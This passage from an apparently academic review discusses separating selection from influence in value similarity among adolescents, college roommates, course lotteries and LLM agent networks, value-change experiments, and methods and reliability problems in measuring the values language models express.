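| Selection: similar values, keeping a friendship | −0.06 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Influence: moving towards friends' values | 2.02* | 3.10* | 1.58* | 2.13* |

Kindschi and colleagues conclude that demographic characteristics matter more for starting friendships and values matter more for keeping them. The first claim is well supported, because pupils were significantly more likely to start friendships with others of the same gender, whereas similar values made no clear difference. The second claim is less certain. The weight of 1.04 means the odds of keeping a friend with the same conservation score are about 2.8 times the odds of keeping one at the opposite extreme, but the 95% interval runs from just under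 1 to about 9.

Influence looks much stronger in the table, but its estimated strength depends on how the model treats people with extreme values. Someone who gives an unusually high rating at one wave will often give a more ordinary one at the next. That brings her closer to most people, including her friends, even if they have had no effect on her. Kindschi and colleagues also fitted a model that included both selection on values and a general drift towards or away from the middle of the scale. In that model, the influence weights fell to 1.64, 0.58, 0.63 and 1.53, and only the first, for concern for others, remained significant. Models with the drift but without selection on values gave mixed results.

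The procedure also produced usable estimates for only 40 to 46 of the 73 networks, depending on the value. The best-supported finding is that adolescents come to share their friends' concern for others, but even this holds only if no unmeasured trait explains the growing similarity.

### Selection and influence among AI agents

Language models can now have company too, as on Chirper.ai, a social media site whose only members are AI agents. A person writes a short description of each agent, and a language model decides what the agent posts and whom it follows. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) studies a year of activity on the site from May 2023. Its main analysis covers about 20,000 English-language agents, 1.5 million posts and 800,000 follow ties.

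The researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, score how masculine or feminine each agent's posts were every week, from 0 (most masculine) to 100 (most feminine). This measures behaviour rather than stated values, but the problem of separating selection from influence is the same. To check the scoring, they had GPT-4o-mini score the tweets of 1,000 people, and it correctly classified 84% of them as men or women. The agents' scores often rose and fell over the year. In every week, agents tended to follow others with similar scores, far more than in networks with randomly shuffled ties.

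Fadaei and colleagues did not use the actor-oriented model. They estimated selection and influence separately, in blocks of about eight weeks.

The test for selection used pairs in which one agent did not yet follow the other, and measured whether a gap in their scores made a new follow less likely. In weeks 1 to 8, a gap one standard deviation larger reduced the odds of a new follow by 17.5%. The effect was not significant in weeks 9 to 16. It reversed in weeks 17 to 32, when agents slightly favoured dissimilar accounts. A preference for similar accounts returned towards the end of the year.

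The test for influence was whether an agent's score moved towards the previous week's average among the accounts it followed. The test compared each agent with itself over time, which removes the effect of stable traits, and allowed for changes that affected all agents in the same week. Because agents can influence each other at the same time, a second estimate used only the part of that average that could be predicted from accounts that those accounts followed but the agent did not.

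With both methods, influence was significant only in weeks 33 to 48. In weeks 41 to 48, when the average score of the accounts an agent followed was one standard deviation higher, the agent's weekly change was 0.05 standard deviations higher by the first method and 0.25 by the second. Selection therefore appeared months before influence. Fadaei and colleagues note that studies of people have often found the same order.

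The evidence for selection has a weakness that Steglich and colleagues warned about. The analysis of new follows accounted for agents following each other back, but not for a tendency to follow the accounts their contacts follow. Clusters of accounts linked in this way were common on the site. The platform also gave each agent a short list of possible actions, so some of the apparent preference may have come from which actions it listed.

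The second estimate of influence assumes that distant accounts affect an agent only through the accounts it follows. A shared topic could break this assumption. If a sports tournament changes how a cluster of sports-loving agents writes, distant accounts will predict an agent's writing without having influenced it. Comparing each agent with itself does not help, because the tournament is temporary. The site also changed the language models behind its agents around July 2023, which makes differences between the early and later months harder to interpret.

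### ValueFlow: changing one agent and following the effect

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by deciding which agents receive which messages. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) did this in *ValueFlow*, using 56 values from a questionnaire by Schwartz. They arranged agents in a network where each agent read the answers of certain others before giving its own. For each value, the agents answered ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour, and another language model scored the answers from 0 (rejects the value) to 10 (endorses it).

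The researchers disturb the network by adding answers from agents prompted to endorse or reject one value as strongly as possible. They then measure the effect in two ways.

The first measure, β-susceptibility, describes a single agent. The researchers vary the average score x of the answers it reads, record the score y of its own answer and fit the line

y = βx + c.

If β is 0.5, raising the average by two points raises the agent's own score by one. If β is zero, the other agents have no effect.

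The second measure, system susceptibility, describes the whole network. It compares the final agents' scores with and without the disturbance:

SS = average change in the final agents' scores ÷ size of the disturbance.

The size of the disturbance is the distance between the disturbed agent's original score and the target score (0 or 10). Changes in either direction count as positive. If the agent starts at 6 and the target is 10, the disturbance is 4. If the final agents then move by one point on average, SS is 1/4, or 0.25.

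Average β over the 56 values ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma-3-27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41. These are older models, so the figures may not apply to current ones. β also varied widely between values. In Qwen3-8B, the model studied most closely, it was low for true friendship and self-discipline, and high for preserving one's public image. Concern for others was the most resistant of Schwartz's four broad groups, with an average β of 0.45. Agents also moved further when they read varied answers than when they read nearly identical ones with about the same average score.

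Liu and colleagues then arranged agents in layers of five, with the agents in each layer reading the previous layer's answers, and disturbed only the first layer. They compared three values with β of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If each layer passed on that share of the change, 94%, 21% and 2% would remain after three layers. In the experiment, the change likewise persisted for the first value and faded quickly for the last. In networks of other shapes, disturbing one agent had more effect when its answers could reach more of the final agents.

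Selection cannot explain these results, because the agents did not choose whose answers to read. Shared training data cannot explain them either, because the same kind of agent gave different answers when only its input changed. But each agent read other agents' answers to the questions it was about to answer, so it may have copied them without any wider change in what it would endorse or do. The experiment does not show whether the shift would last once those answers were removed from its input.

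Researchers can rarely run such an experiment on people. They would have to assign people's friends and make some of those friends sincerely reject honesty or loyalty on request. Because they couldn't return a person to the same starting point and repeat the week with different company, they would usually have to compare different people, and would need enough of them for their other differences to average out. With agents, they can run the same model from the same prompt with and without the disturbance, and repeat this for 56 values and many networks.

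## Changing people's values or settings by experiment

Experiments on people's values are harder to arrange than experiments on agents, but some are possible, and they answer two different questions.

An experimenter can assign people to a setting at random. Suppose a lottery sends half of the trainee nurses in a group to a hospice and the other half to an outpatient clinic. If those at the hospice later rate benevolence higher than those at the clinic, the setting has influenced their values, because the lottery ruled out selection. An experimenter can also try to change a value, for example by using a lottery to decide which trainees do a writing exercise about the importance of caring. If the trainees who do the exercise then stay late with patients more often than the others, it has changed their behaviour, possibly by making them value caring more.

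The hospice experiment would not show whether valuing benevolence makes nurses stay late, and the writing experiment would not show whether hospices change people. Neither would show how much selection occurs when nurses choose their own jobs, because the lottery removes that choice.

### Students who did not choose their roommates

American students' politics affect where they choose to study. In *Political Views and College Choices in a Polarized America*, Acton, Cook and Ugalde (2025) asked college students how likely they would be to choose hypothetical colleges. They estimate that liberal students would pay $2,617 more for a college with 10 percentage points fewer conservatives and 10 points more moderates. Conservative students would pay $2,201 more for one with 10 points fewer liberals.

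The choices were hypothetical, and college may already have shaped the participants' views. But Acton and colleagues also analysed a survey that first-year students complete before classes begin. They found that liberal and conservative students have increasingly gone to different colleges since the 1980s. Differences in race, gender, religion, home region and school grades explain little of that change.

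But many of these students do not choose their first roommate, so researchers can use roommates to study influence. *College roommates have a modest but significant influence* (Strother, Piston and colleagues, 2020) surveyed first-year students at two large universities at the start of the year and again seven months later. Roommate assignment was close to random, but the universities matched roommates partly on questionnaires about their habits and preferences.

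According to Times Higher Education, the share of students who called themselves liberal or far left fell from 47% to 44%, and the share who called themselves conservative or far right rose from 18% to 19%. Among students whose roommate had different politics, fewer than a quarter changed their position. More than three quarters of those who changed moved towards their roommate.

We might see a similar result even if roommates had no influence on each other. A liberal on a three-point scale can only move to the right, and any roommate with different politics is also to the right. Suppose 47% of students are liberal, 35% moderate and 18% conservative, and the university assigns rooms at random. Everyone is equally likely to change, and moderates who change are equally likely to go either way. Among students whose roommate had different politics, about 82% of those who changed would then move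 towards the roommate without being influenced. The real survey also offered "far left" and "far right", which would lower this figure, but it could still be well above half.

A fairer test compares students who started with the same politics and then got different roommates. Strother and colleagues conclude that roommates influence each other modestly. A later summary, *College roommates influence each other's political ideology* (Strother, 2021), describes students as becoming a little more conservative or a little more liberal, depending on the roommate. The second survey took place while most pairs were presumably still living together, so it cannot show whether the change lasted.

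Roommates may affect particular attitudes without changing someone's general politics. Acton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun in which liberal students with a moderate or conservative roommate came to view conservatives more favourably but kept their own ideology. They also cite Boisjoly and colleagues (2006), who found that White students became more supportive of affirmative action after a university assigned them Black roommates.

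Random assignment rules out selection but not every common cause. Roommates also share a building, so a campaign in their corridor could change both of them. *An Assessment of Health Behavior Peer Effects in Peking University Dormitories* deals with this by comparing students within the same building. Researchers can also limit their data on the roommate to information from before the move, since nothing on campus can have affected it.

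Roommates seem to influence behaviour too. PoliSciData's *College Roommates Shape Voting as Much as Parents* summarises a study in which Matthew Pietryka and Brad Gomez checked the official voting records of randomly assigned roommates. Even if one roommate caused the other to vote, we would not know whether the second had come to value voting more or had gone along to keep a friend company.

### Lotteries for courses and other settings

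A lottery for places on economics courses could help show whether economics students are more self-interested because the subject attracts self-interested people or because the courses make them so. Researchers would test for selection by comparing applicants with other students before the course began, and for influence by comparing lottery winners with losers afterwards.

Suppose 200 people apply for 100 places to study economics, and a lottery decides who gets them. A year later, each applicant divides 100 kroner between themselves and a charity. The winners give 40 kroner on average and the losers give 44. All the winners studied economics, but so did half of the losers, at other universities. Winning therefore raised the share who studied economics by only 50 percentage points, so the estimated effect of studying it is −4 ÷ 0.5 = −8 kroner. Leaving out the losers who studied economics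 elsewhere would reintroduce selection, because they are probably the applicants keenest on the subject. The calculation assumes that winning affected giving only through studying economics. If losing the lottery made some people more sympathetic to others who had been unlucky, the estimate would be wrong.

Researchers can sometimes impose a much bigger change of setting. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, describe an experiment in which four people lived in a sealed habitat in China for 180 days to simulate a space mission. Their ratings of benevolence rose, while those of universalism and power fell. Russo and colleagues suggest that adapting to a new situation may be the most effective way to change values. The experiment is weak evidence for that because it had only four participants and no comparison group.

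### Exercises that change values

Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments from 14 articles that were designed to change how important people consider one or more of Schwartz's values. Most exercises were short, and most participants were students. Nearly all the experiments changed the participants' ratings, usually by a small to medium amount.

**Self-confrontation** makes people notice a gap between their own values and those of others they might want to resemble. Maio and colleagues (2009) had 175 British students rank their values, then showed them an invented ranking, presented as their peers' average, that put one group of values at the top. The students compared the two rankings, read a short essay about the top values and wrote about why their peers might hold them. Their ratings of those values rose, and their ratings of the opposite values on Schwartz's circle fell.

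The experiment recorded ratings but no behaviour, and students who were shown what their peers supposedly value could have guessed which answer the researchers wanted and given it. Ratings of the opposite values also fell, which is slight evidence against this explanation, because the students had no obvious reason to lower those ratings to please anyone. But raising one rating may make other values seem less important by comparison.

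In **self-persuasion**, people produce the arguments themselves. *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) combined it with other techniques in a 30-minute exercise intended to raise benevolence. According to Russo and colleagues, participants went through a checklist of helpful acts, described a time when they had helped someone and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. A control group did a similar exercise about how flexible personality is.

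Arieli and colleagues ran three experiments with 142 students in total. The exercise raised ratings of benevolence in the United States and then in Israel. In the second experiment, it also made students more willing to volunteer, which is closer to behaviour than a rating of values but doesn't show whether they actually helped. In the third, the rise in benevolence lasted at least four weeks. The review gives the effect on benevolence as 0.53 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.43 after four weeks in the third.

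These estimates are imprecise because, with about 47 people per experiment, a simple comparison of two groups has a margin of error of nearly 0.6 standard deviations. Measuring everyone beforehand can reduce it. Students who had just written an essay in praise of helping might also have rated helping highly to seem consistent, though that motive is less likely to explain the ratings they gave four weeks later.

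**Priming** brings a value to mind, sometimes without the person noticing. In one of Verplanken and Holland's experiments, participants made sentences from scrambled words about the environment, which was meant to activate universalism. Russo and colleagues explain that in most priming experiments, researchers try to make a value easier to recall and then look for matching behaviour, without measuring whether the value has become more important. They add that the effect is usually temporary unless the priming is repeated.

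Several priming experiments have measured behaviour. Nezlek describes one by Sagiv and colleagues, in which 81 students played a game that let them contribute to a shared charity. Drawing attention to certain values affected how much they cooperated. The Common Cause Foundation summarises experiments by Maio and colleagues in which students primed with benevolence offered more time for future research. In a separate test, benevolence priming reduced achievement-related behaviour, as expected from Schwartz's circle of values.

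These results suggest that a value can affect behaviour when someone is thinking about it. They are weaker evidence that behaviour would change if the value became permanently more important, because a reminder can affect what someone does next without changing what matters to her.

### How lasting the changes are

In another exercise from the review, students rated concern for others higher after listing reasons why such values were or were not important to them. This may be because people rarely have to defend values everyone around them shares, so thinking about the reasons can change their minds. In other exercises, people rated benevolence higher after thinking about their own death or remembering a parent who had comforted them.

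If so many brief exercises can change a rating, the rating may partly reflect a passing mood or line of thought. Only two of the reviewed studies followed participants for long enough to address this. Arieli and colleagues measured participants' values again after four weeks. Hirose, in Japan, had participants imagine how they would feel if they achieved each of their values, and measured those values again after three months. The increase remained for only three values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. When researchers test many values, a few may stay high by chance.

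Russo and colleagues also warn that journals may have published the successful experiments and not the failures. That could explain why almost every small experiment in the review succeeded.

### From a change in a value to a change in behaviour

Suppose an exercise raises benevolence by 0.2 standard deviations, and the share of participants who volunteer is 34%, compared with 30% in the control group. We can estimate the influence of the value on behaviour by dividing one effect by the other:

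effect of the exercise on volunteering ÷ effect of the exercise on the value = 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 percentage points per standard deviation.

If this estimate held for larger changes, raising benevolence by one standard deviation would increase volunteering from 30% to 50%. But the calculation is valid only if the exercise affects volunteering through benevolence alone.

Suppose the exercise also mentions a local charity that needs help. Some participants may volunteer because they now know about the charity, even if they value helping no more than before. If *d* of the 4 percentage points come from such direct effects, the true effect of the value is (4 − *d*) ÷ 0.2.

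| Direct effect of the exercise | True effect of one standard deviation of benevolence |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 points |
| 1 point | 15 points |
| 2 points | 10 points |
| 4 points | 0 points |

Dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error by five, so each point of direct effect lowers the answer by five points. Participants who try to please the researcher can cause an error in the other direction. If the value really rose by only 0.1, the rest of the reported rise was politeness, and there was no direct effect, the true effect would be 40 points per standard deviation.

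Even an ideal exercise might not meet the condition, because changing one value can change others. In the self-confrontation experiment, raising one group of values lowered the opposite group. If an exercise makes people care more about others and less about their careers, either change could lead them to volunteer.

The same arithmetic gives an implausibly strong link between benevolence and helping in the experiments by Arieli and colleagues. In the review, the effect on helping is 0.64 standard deviations, larger than the effect of 0.53 on the value. If the exercise affected helping only through benevolence, raising benevolence by one standard deviation would raise willingness to help by about 1.2, a much stronger link than those between values and behaviour in the panels of children. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different small experiments, but the exercise may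 well have affected helping directly. Going through a list of helpful acts could remind people of things they can easily do.

The problem is greater for longer programmes. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes an 11-day programme that included writing about values and watching a video of helpful behaviour. A programme like this may be effective at increasing helping, but it would be a poor test of whether values cause helping.

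Direct effects can also last. PsyPost reports an experiment in which Grant and Dutton had people reflect on times they had given help, times they had received it, or a neutral topic. Later, 46% of those who had reflected on giving donated part of their $5 payment to earthquake relief, compared with 21% and 13% in the other groups. Real donations are a good measure of behaviour, but they do not show whether the exercise made people value helping more or, for instance, see themselves as people who give.

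Testing any of this takes far more people than most experiments have had. Researchers would need about 2,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 34%. The largest experiment in the review had 276 people in total.

The answer may also differ between people. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, followed 2,875 Australians for two years and found that the values people considered more important tended to be more stable. An exercise might therefore mostly change values that people do not hold strongly, and its effect on those people may be a poor guide to its effect on people with strong convictions. Lake and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the correlation between valuing tradition and matching behaviour a year later was 0.63 among people who valued tradition highly,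 but only 0.22 among those who did not.

### Teaching students about the ethics of eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) measured both what students said and what they bought. They tried to change students' opinions on whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. This is more specific than any of Schwartz's values, but the design raises the same questions.

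Researchers divided students in four large philosophy courses at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an article arguing for vegetarianism, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional video that included factory farm footage. The other group had a similar lesson about giving to charity. About a week later, students received an anonymous questionnaire. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students, and arranged for students to receive $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant.

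| | Meat ethics lesson | Charity lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical | 43% | 29% |
| Purchases with meat before the lesson | 52% | 52% |
| Purchases with meat after the lesson | 45% | 52% |
| Vegetarian or vegan voucher purchases | 10% | 10% |

The figures for before and after the lesson include only purchases of at least $4.99, which excludes most snacks. The vouchers showed no effect, but students redeemed only a third of them, and the 95% interval includes differences of up to about six points in either direction.

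The students' purchases are hard to explain as attempts to please their teachers, because the students did not know that anyone would examine what they bought. Their questionnaire answers are more open to doubt, although the researchers assured them that nobody would connect the answers with their names. The charity lesson provides another check. Its reading argued against spending on luxuries, yet students who had that lesson were less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid such spending.

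Students were assigned to groups almost at random in the spring courses, but less randomly in the autumn. Teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who taught meat ethics were vegetarians. Schwitzgebel and colleagues estimated that the odds of a purchase containing meat fell by 28% (95% interval 3% to 46%), after allowing for repeated purchases by the same student.

#### Did the change in opinion cause the change in purchases?

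The lesson raised agreement by 14 percentage points and lowered meat purchases by about 6.6 points relative to the charity group. If students bought less meat only because they had come to agree, those who changed their minds would have had to cut their meat purchases by 6.6 ÷ 0.14 = 47 points, from 52% to about 5%, making them almost vegetarian. But when Schwitzgebel and colleagues looked for new vegetarians in the receipts, they found only one clear case; many students had apparently cut down a little.

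Counting only agreement may miss students who became more doubtful about meat without going as far as agreeing. On the full seven-point scale, average opinion differed between the groups by 0.35 standard deviations. If purchases differed between the groups only because opinions did, each standard deviation of opinion would have to reduce meat purchases by about 19 points. But the correlation between students' opinions and their later purchases was only −0.13, which implies a difference of at most about 6.5 points per standard deviation of opinion, because the standard deviation of a percentage can hardly exceed 50 points.

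Noise in the questionnaire or the receipts could have weakened that correlation, and a correlation does not measure causation. Still, the gap between 19 and 6.5 suggests that the lesson also worked in other ways. Schwitzgebel and colleagues propose that the material may have made meat less appealing, that students who already disapproved of factory farming may have made firmer plans, or that a vegetarian teacher may have made avoiding meat seem more normal.

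#### A second experiment

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) tested two of these possibilities. Most of the new teaching assistants ate meat, and only half of the classes watched the video. All the philosophy students had the lesson this time, so the researchers compared their purchases with those of 226 students who were not taking the courses. Students were not randomly assigned to these two groups, though the groups had bought meat about equally often beforehand.

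Among the 113 philosophy students with purchase records, the share of all purchases that contained meat fell from 30% to 23%, while it stayed at about 30% in the comparison group. The fall was similar whether or not the teaching assistant was vegetarian, so the first result probably did not depend on having vegetarian teachers.

| | Agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, before and after | Purchases with meat, before and after |
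|---|---|---|
| Classes with the video | 35% to 51% | 30% to 21% |
| Classes without the video | 37% to 56% | 30% to 25% |

The video did not increase the change in opinion, but purchases fell further in the classes that watched it. We would expect this if the footage put people off meat without changing their moral views. But only about 56 students in each group had purchase records, so the difference may be due to chance.

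Classmates may also have influenced students. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% across classes, and in one class a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. A student who skips meat because her classmates do has changed her behaviour without necessarily changing her values.

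In the first experiment, Schwitzgebel and colleagues found no sign that the effect faded over several weeks, though they had few purchases to test this with. Jalil and colleagues followed students for longer in an experiment that the 2021 article describes. They taught five of ten economics classes about the effects of meat on the climate and on health, and examined 49,289 meals that 215 students bought over an academic year. In those five classes, the share of meals with meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its original level by the end of the year.

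## Measuring the values a language model expresses

Researchers need a sound way to measure a language model's values before they can test whether its stated values match its actions, or whether those values changed between checkpoints. An unstable measure can hide a real link between values and behaviour. Measuring both with the same answer format can also make them appear linked when they aren't.

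### Four kinds of value probe

A value probe is a prompt or set of prompts for finding out which values a model expresses. Most probes take one of four forms. The table shows how each might measure benevolence. The first example uses one of Schwartz's portraits, and the rest use invented wording.

| Probe | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire item | How much is this person like you? "It's very important to him to help the people around him." | The rating, averaged over all the benevolence items |
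| Forced choice | Which matters more, helping people close to you or being successful? | The share of its comparisons that benevolence wins |
| Dilemma | A friend needs help tonight, but you have to prepare for a promotion interview. Do you help or prepare? | A win for benevolence if the model chooses to help |
| Open question | What should someone in that situation do, and why? | Another model's rating of how strongly the answer supports benevolence |

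A model can rate every value highly on a questionnaire, but a forced choice makes it rank one value above another. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) used forced choices and found that, in Claude Haiku 4.5, universalism won 92.2% of its comparisons and power won 5.3%.

In a dilemma, each action may serve several values, and some values are more often compared with ones the model favors. Researchers therefore often use Elo ratings, a method from chess. A value's rating rises when the model picks an action that serves it, and rises more if the rejected action served highly rated values.

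Open-ended questions are closest to how people use these models, but the result depends on how the answers are scored. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers in five ways. One method found no value in 47% of the answers, while another found several values in 96%. Human judgement doesn't settle which method is right, because three people who labelled 200 of the answers agreed only moderately.

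Scores from open questions can still be informative. In *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a model scored each answer for two competing values, and the researchers turned the scores into a ranking of values for each model tested. The rankings correctly predicted the outcome of new comparisons 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

The four forms can give different results for the same model. Chetvergov and colleagues gave 35 model versions the same 5,144 situations in three forms: rating each possible response alone, choosing between two responses, and answering freely. Seventeen versions gave enough usable answers to compare their rankings of Schwartz's ten values across the three forms. The median correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers.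 A separate 40-item questionnaire had almost no correlation with the free answers (0.04, in 14 versions). Some of this disagreement may come from the scorer, which detected too little in the free answers to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

GLM-4.7 gave different answers to one situation about a divorce. It gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network, but chose a different response when it compared them in pairs. When it wrote its own answer, it recommended a lawyer and a plan.

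### Three ways of reading an answer

Even with a multiple-choice question, researchers have to decide what counts as the model's answer. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods, each of which divides 100% among the options.

Suppose the question is whether helping others is important, and the options are "A. Important" and "B. Not important". A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token.

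**Token likelihood** uses the probability that the model assigns to each label as the first token of its answer. If "A" has a probability of 0.30 and "B" has 0.20, we divide each by their total of 0.50, which gives A 60% and B 40%.

**Sequence perplexity** uses the whole answer, including the words after the label. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a likely answer has a low perplexity. The share of option *i* is

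(1 ÷ perplexity of *i*) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ perplexity over all options).

"A" is an ordinary English word, so a model that writes it may continue with something other than "Important". Suppose the rest of the answer is one token, with a probability of 0.40 after "A" and 0.90 after "B". The geometric means are √(0.30 × 0.40) = 0.35 and √(0.20 × 0.90) = 0.42. A now gets 45% and B gets 55%, so the preferred answer changes from A to B.

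To measure values from **generated text**, researchers ask the model the same question several times and count its answers. Shen and colleagues split any reply that declines to choose equally between the options, so a model that picks A six times, picks B three times and declines once gets 65% for A and 35% for B. Counting answers is often the only option for commercial models, because their developers rarely release the full probabilities.

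Shen and colleagues asked ten language models, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, 206 questions from the World Values Survey. They used three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, one that started the model's reply for it, and one that included an unrelated example question. They also reversed the order of the answer options and replaced their letters with other labels, such as numbers.

None of these changes affects what the question means, so a model with a stable value should give the same answer each time. But some models favour an option because of its place in the list. Researchers often call this selection bias, but "option-order bias" is clearer, since nobody has entered or left a setting because of their values.

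| Method | When the prompt changed | When the order or labels changed | Correlation with ratings of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token likelihood | Often gave a different answer | Less stable than generated text in Llama and Qwen models | Mostly weak |
| Sequence perplexity | Changed least on average | Most stable | Mostly weak |
| Generated text | No more stable overall than token likelihood | More stable than token likelihood in Llama and Qwen models | Mostly weak, but about 0.4 in two Qwen models |

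All three methods were unstable, though less so in larger models. Shen and colleagues conclude that sequence perplexity is the most robust, but part of its advantage may come from how it is calculated. The options appear in the prompt, so once a model has written a label, the words that follow are usually very likely. Perplexity averages over all these tokens, which brings the options' shares closer together. Suppose the two labels have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and three nearly certain tokens follow each. Token likelihood gives the options shares of 75% and 25%, but perplexity gives about 57% and 43%. Shares that are always close to equal can't move far when the prompt changes. The calculation doesn't explain why the preferred answer also changed less often in several models.

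Stability is also not enough. As Shen and colleagues point out, a method that always gave every option the same share would be stable but uninformative. They therefore had GPT-4-turbo write situations for each question, with two actions that reflected opposite values. In one, a couple must decide whether an elderly parent should move in with them. Each model rated both actions, and the researchers compared the ratings with the values they had measured.

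Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3, and some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one. No method was consistently best. These were ratings of described actions, so they do not show what the models would do.

### Allowing "equal" and "it depends"

A forced choice hides the difference between a strong preference and no preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied what happens when models can decline to choose. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice, in two steps:

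- **Stated preferences:** the model said which of two values should take priority when they conflict. The researchers used every pair of values, in both orders and five phrasings.
- **Revealed preferences:** the model chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, and Elo ratings turned the choices into a ranking of the values. In one, an AI system is monitoring a clinical trial.

They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings for each model. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

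| Stated step | Revealed step | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Much higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

Adding neutral options to the stated step raised the correlation, but adding them to the revealed step as well lowered it. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of both rankings. In the stated step, this removed comparisons where the model had little preference, and the remaining answers better matched its choices in the dilemmas. In the revealed step, many models answered "equal" or "depends" so often that too few choices remained for a dependable ranking.

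The stated step had 1,200 questions, and each value appeared in 150 of them. If a model gave neutral answers to 90% of the questions, only about 15 comparisons per value would remain. The share of neutral answers in this step ranged from 48% to 100%. The low correlations in the last row therefore don't show that these models' values and choices are unrelated.

Some neutral answers may also reflect option-order bias. The researchers swapped the order of the two values, but "equal" and "depends" were always the third and fourth options, so a model that tends to pick later options would look neutral.

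The correlation of 0.7 is evidence that strong stated preferences are associated with choices in dilemmas, but it covers only the comparisons in which the model gave a definite answer. A study that reports one correlation without its answer format omits a detail that can change the result from 0.2 to 0.7.

### How much answers vary

**Repeated sampling.** Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four small models each question ten times. The table shows the share of questions on which a model changed its answer at least once.

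| Model | Questionnaire with six options | Dilemmas with two actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |

This test is strict, because a model that gave its usual answer 95% of the time would still change its answer at least once in ten tries on 40% of questions. But perfect repetition can also mislead. Mistral-7B never changed its questionnaire answers when the prompt stayed the same, yet after small changes to the prompt, its answers matched the originals only 21% of the time.

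Repeating a question cannot remove option-order bias either, because the bias affects every repetition. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 picked the option in one position up to 92% of the time. Brucks and Toubia averaged over every arrangement of the prompt to correct for this. For a question with two options, asking it in both orders is an easy remedy.

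**Response length.** Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the short and long answers that five families of models gave to 1,360 everyday dilemmas. For short answers, they inferred a model's values from the action it chose. For long answers, they asked the model for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the most important values, and ranked the values in that order.

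The values inferred from short answers correlated only weakly with those inferred from long answers. Value rankings based on 5 arguments also differed from those based on 10 or 20, which were more similar to each other. Fine-tuning and preference optimization improved consistency only modestly. Some of the gap between short and long answers may arise because Nair and Wang used a different method to infer values from each, but this can't explain the differences between long answers, which they all scored in the same way.

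**Role and tone.** Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two defensible actions and varied the role each model played, among other things. Scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in much the same order. A stable order is enough to compare models, but not to describe one model by its score. *Stick to your Role!* tests for a stable order within a single model. The model plays a set of characters, and the researchers check whether the characters who rate a value higher than the others still do so when the topic of conversation changes. They also check whether each character's ranking of the values stays the same.

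Individual questions can be much less dependable. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions about topics such as religion, trust and national pride, with 30 versions of the instructions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. For each model and question they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over prompts) ÷ spread between models.

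The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Changing only the tone moved one model on a map of cultural values by about the distance between some countries. Adding the two spreads overstates the noise because independent errors partly cancel, so two spreads of 0.6 combine to about 0.85, not 1.2. The ratio also describes one answer to one question, and averaging over many prompts would reduce the noise considerably.

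Du and colleagues tested persuasion by having a second copy of the same model argue for whichever option the first copy had rejected. Llama-3-8B changed its choice in 91.9% of the dilemmas after one round, while Mistral-7B was the most stable model in these dilemmas. The argument may have really influenced the model, so such a change is not necessarily a measurement error. But if one argument from an equally capable model can reverse an answer, that answer is a poor guide to what the model will favour later in a conversation.

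### How an unstable measure hides a link

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects lasting differences rather than random error. Researchers can estimate it by measuring the same models twice and correlating the results. If the errors in two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

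*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that when 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice, with identical prompts, the two answers matched 70.5% of the time and correlated at 0.55. The correlation was 0.915 for an average over 35 repeated items.

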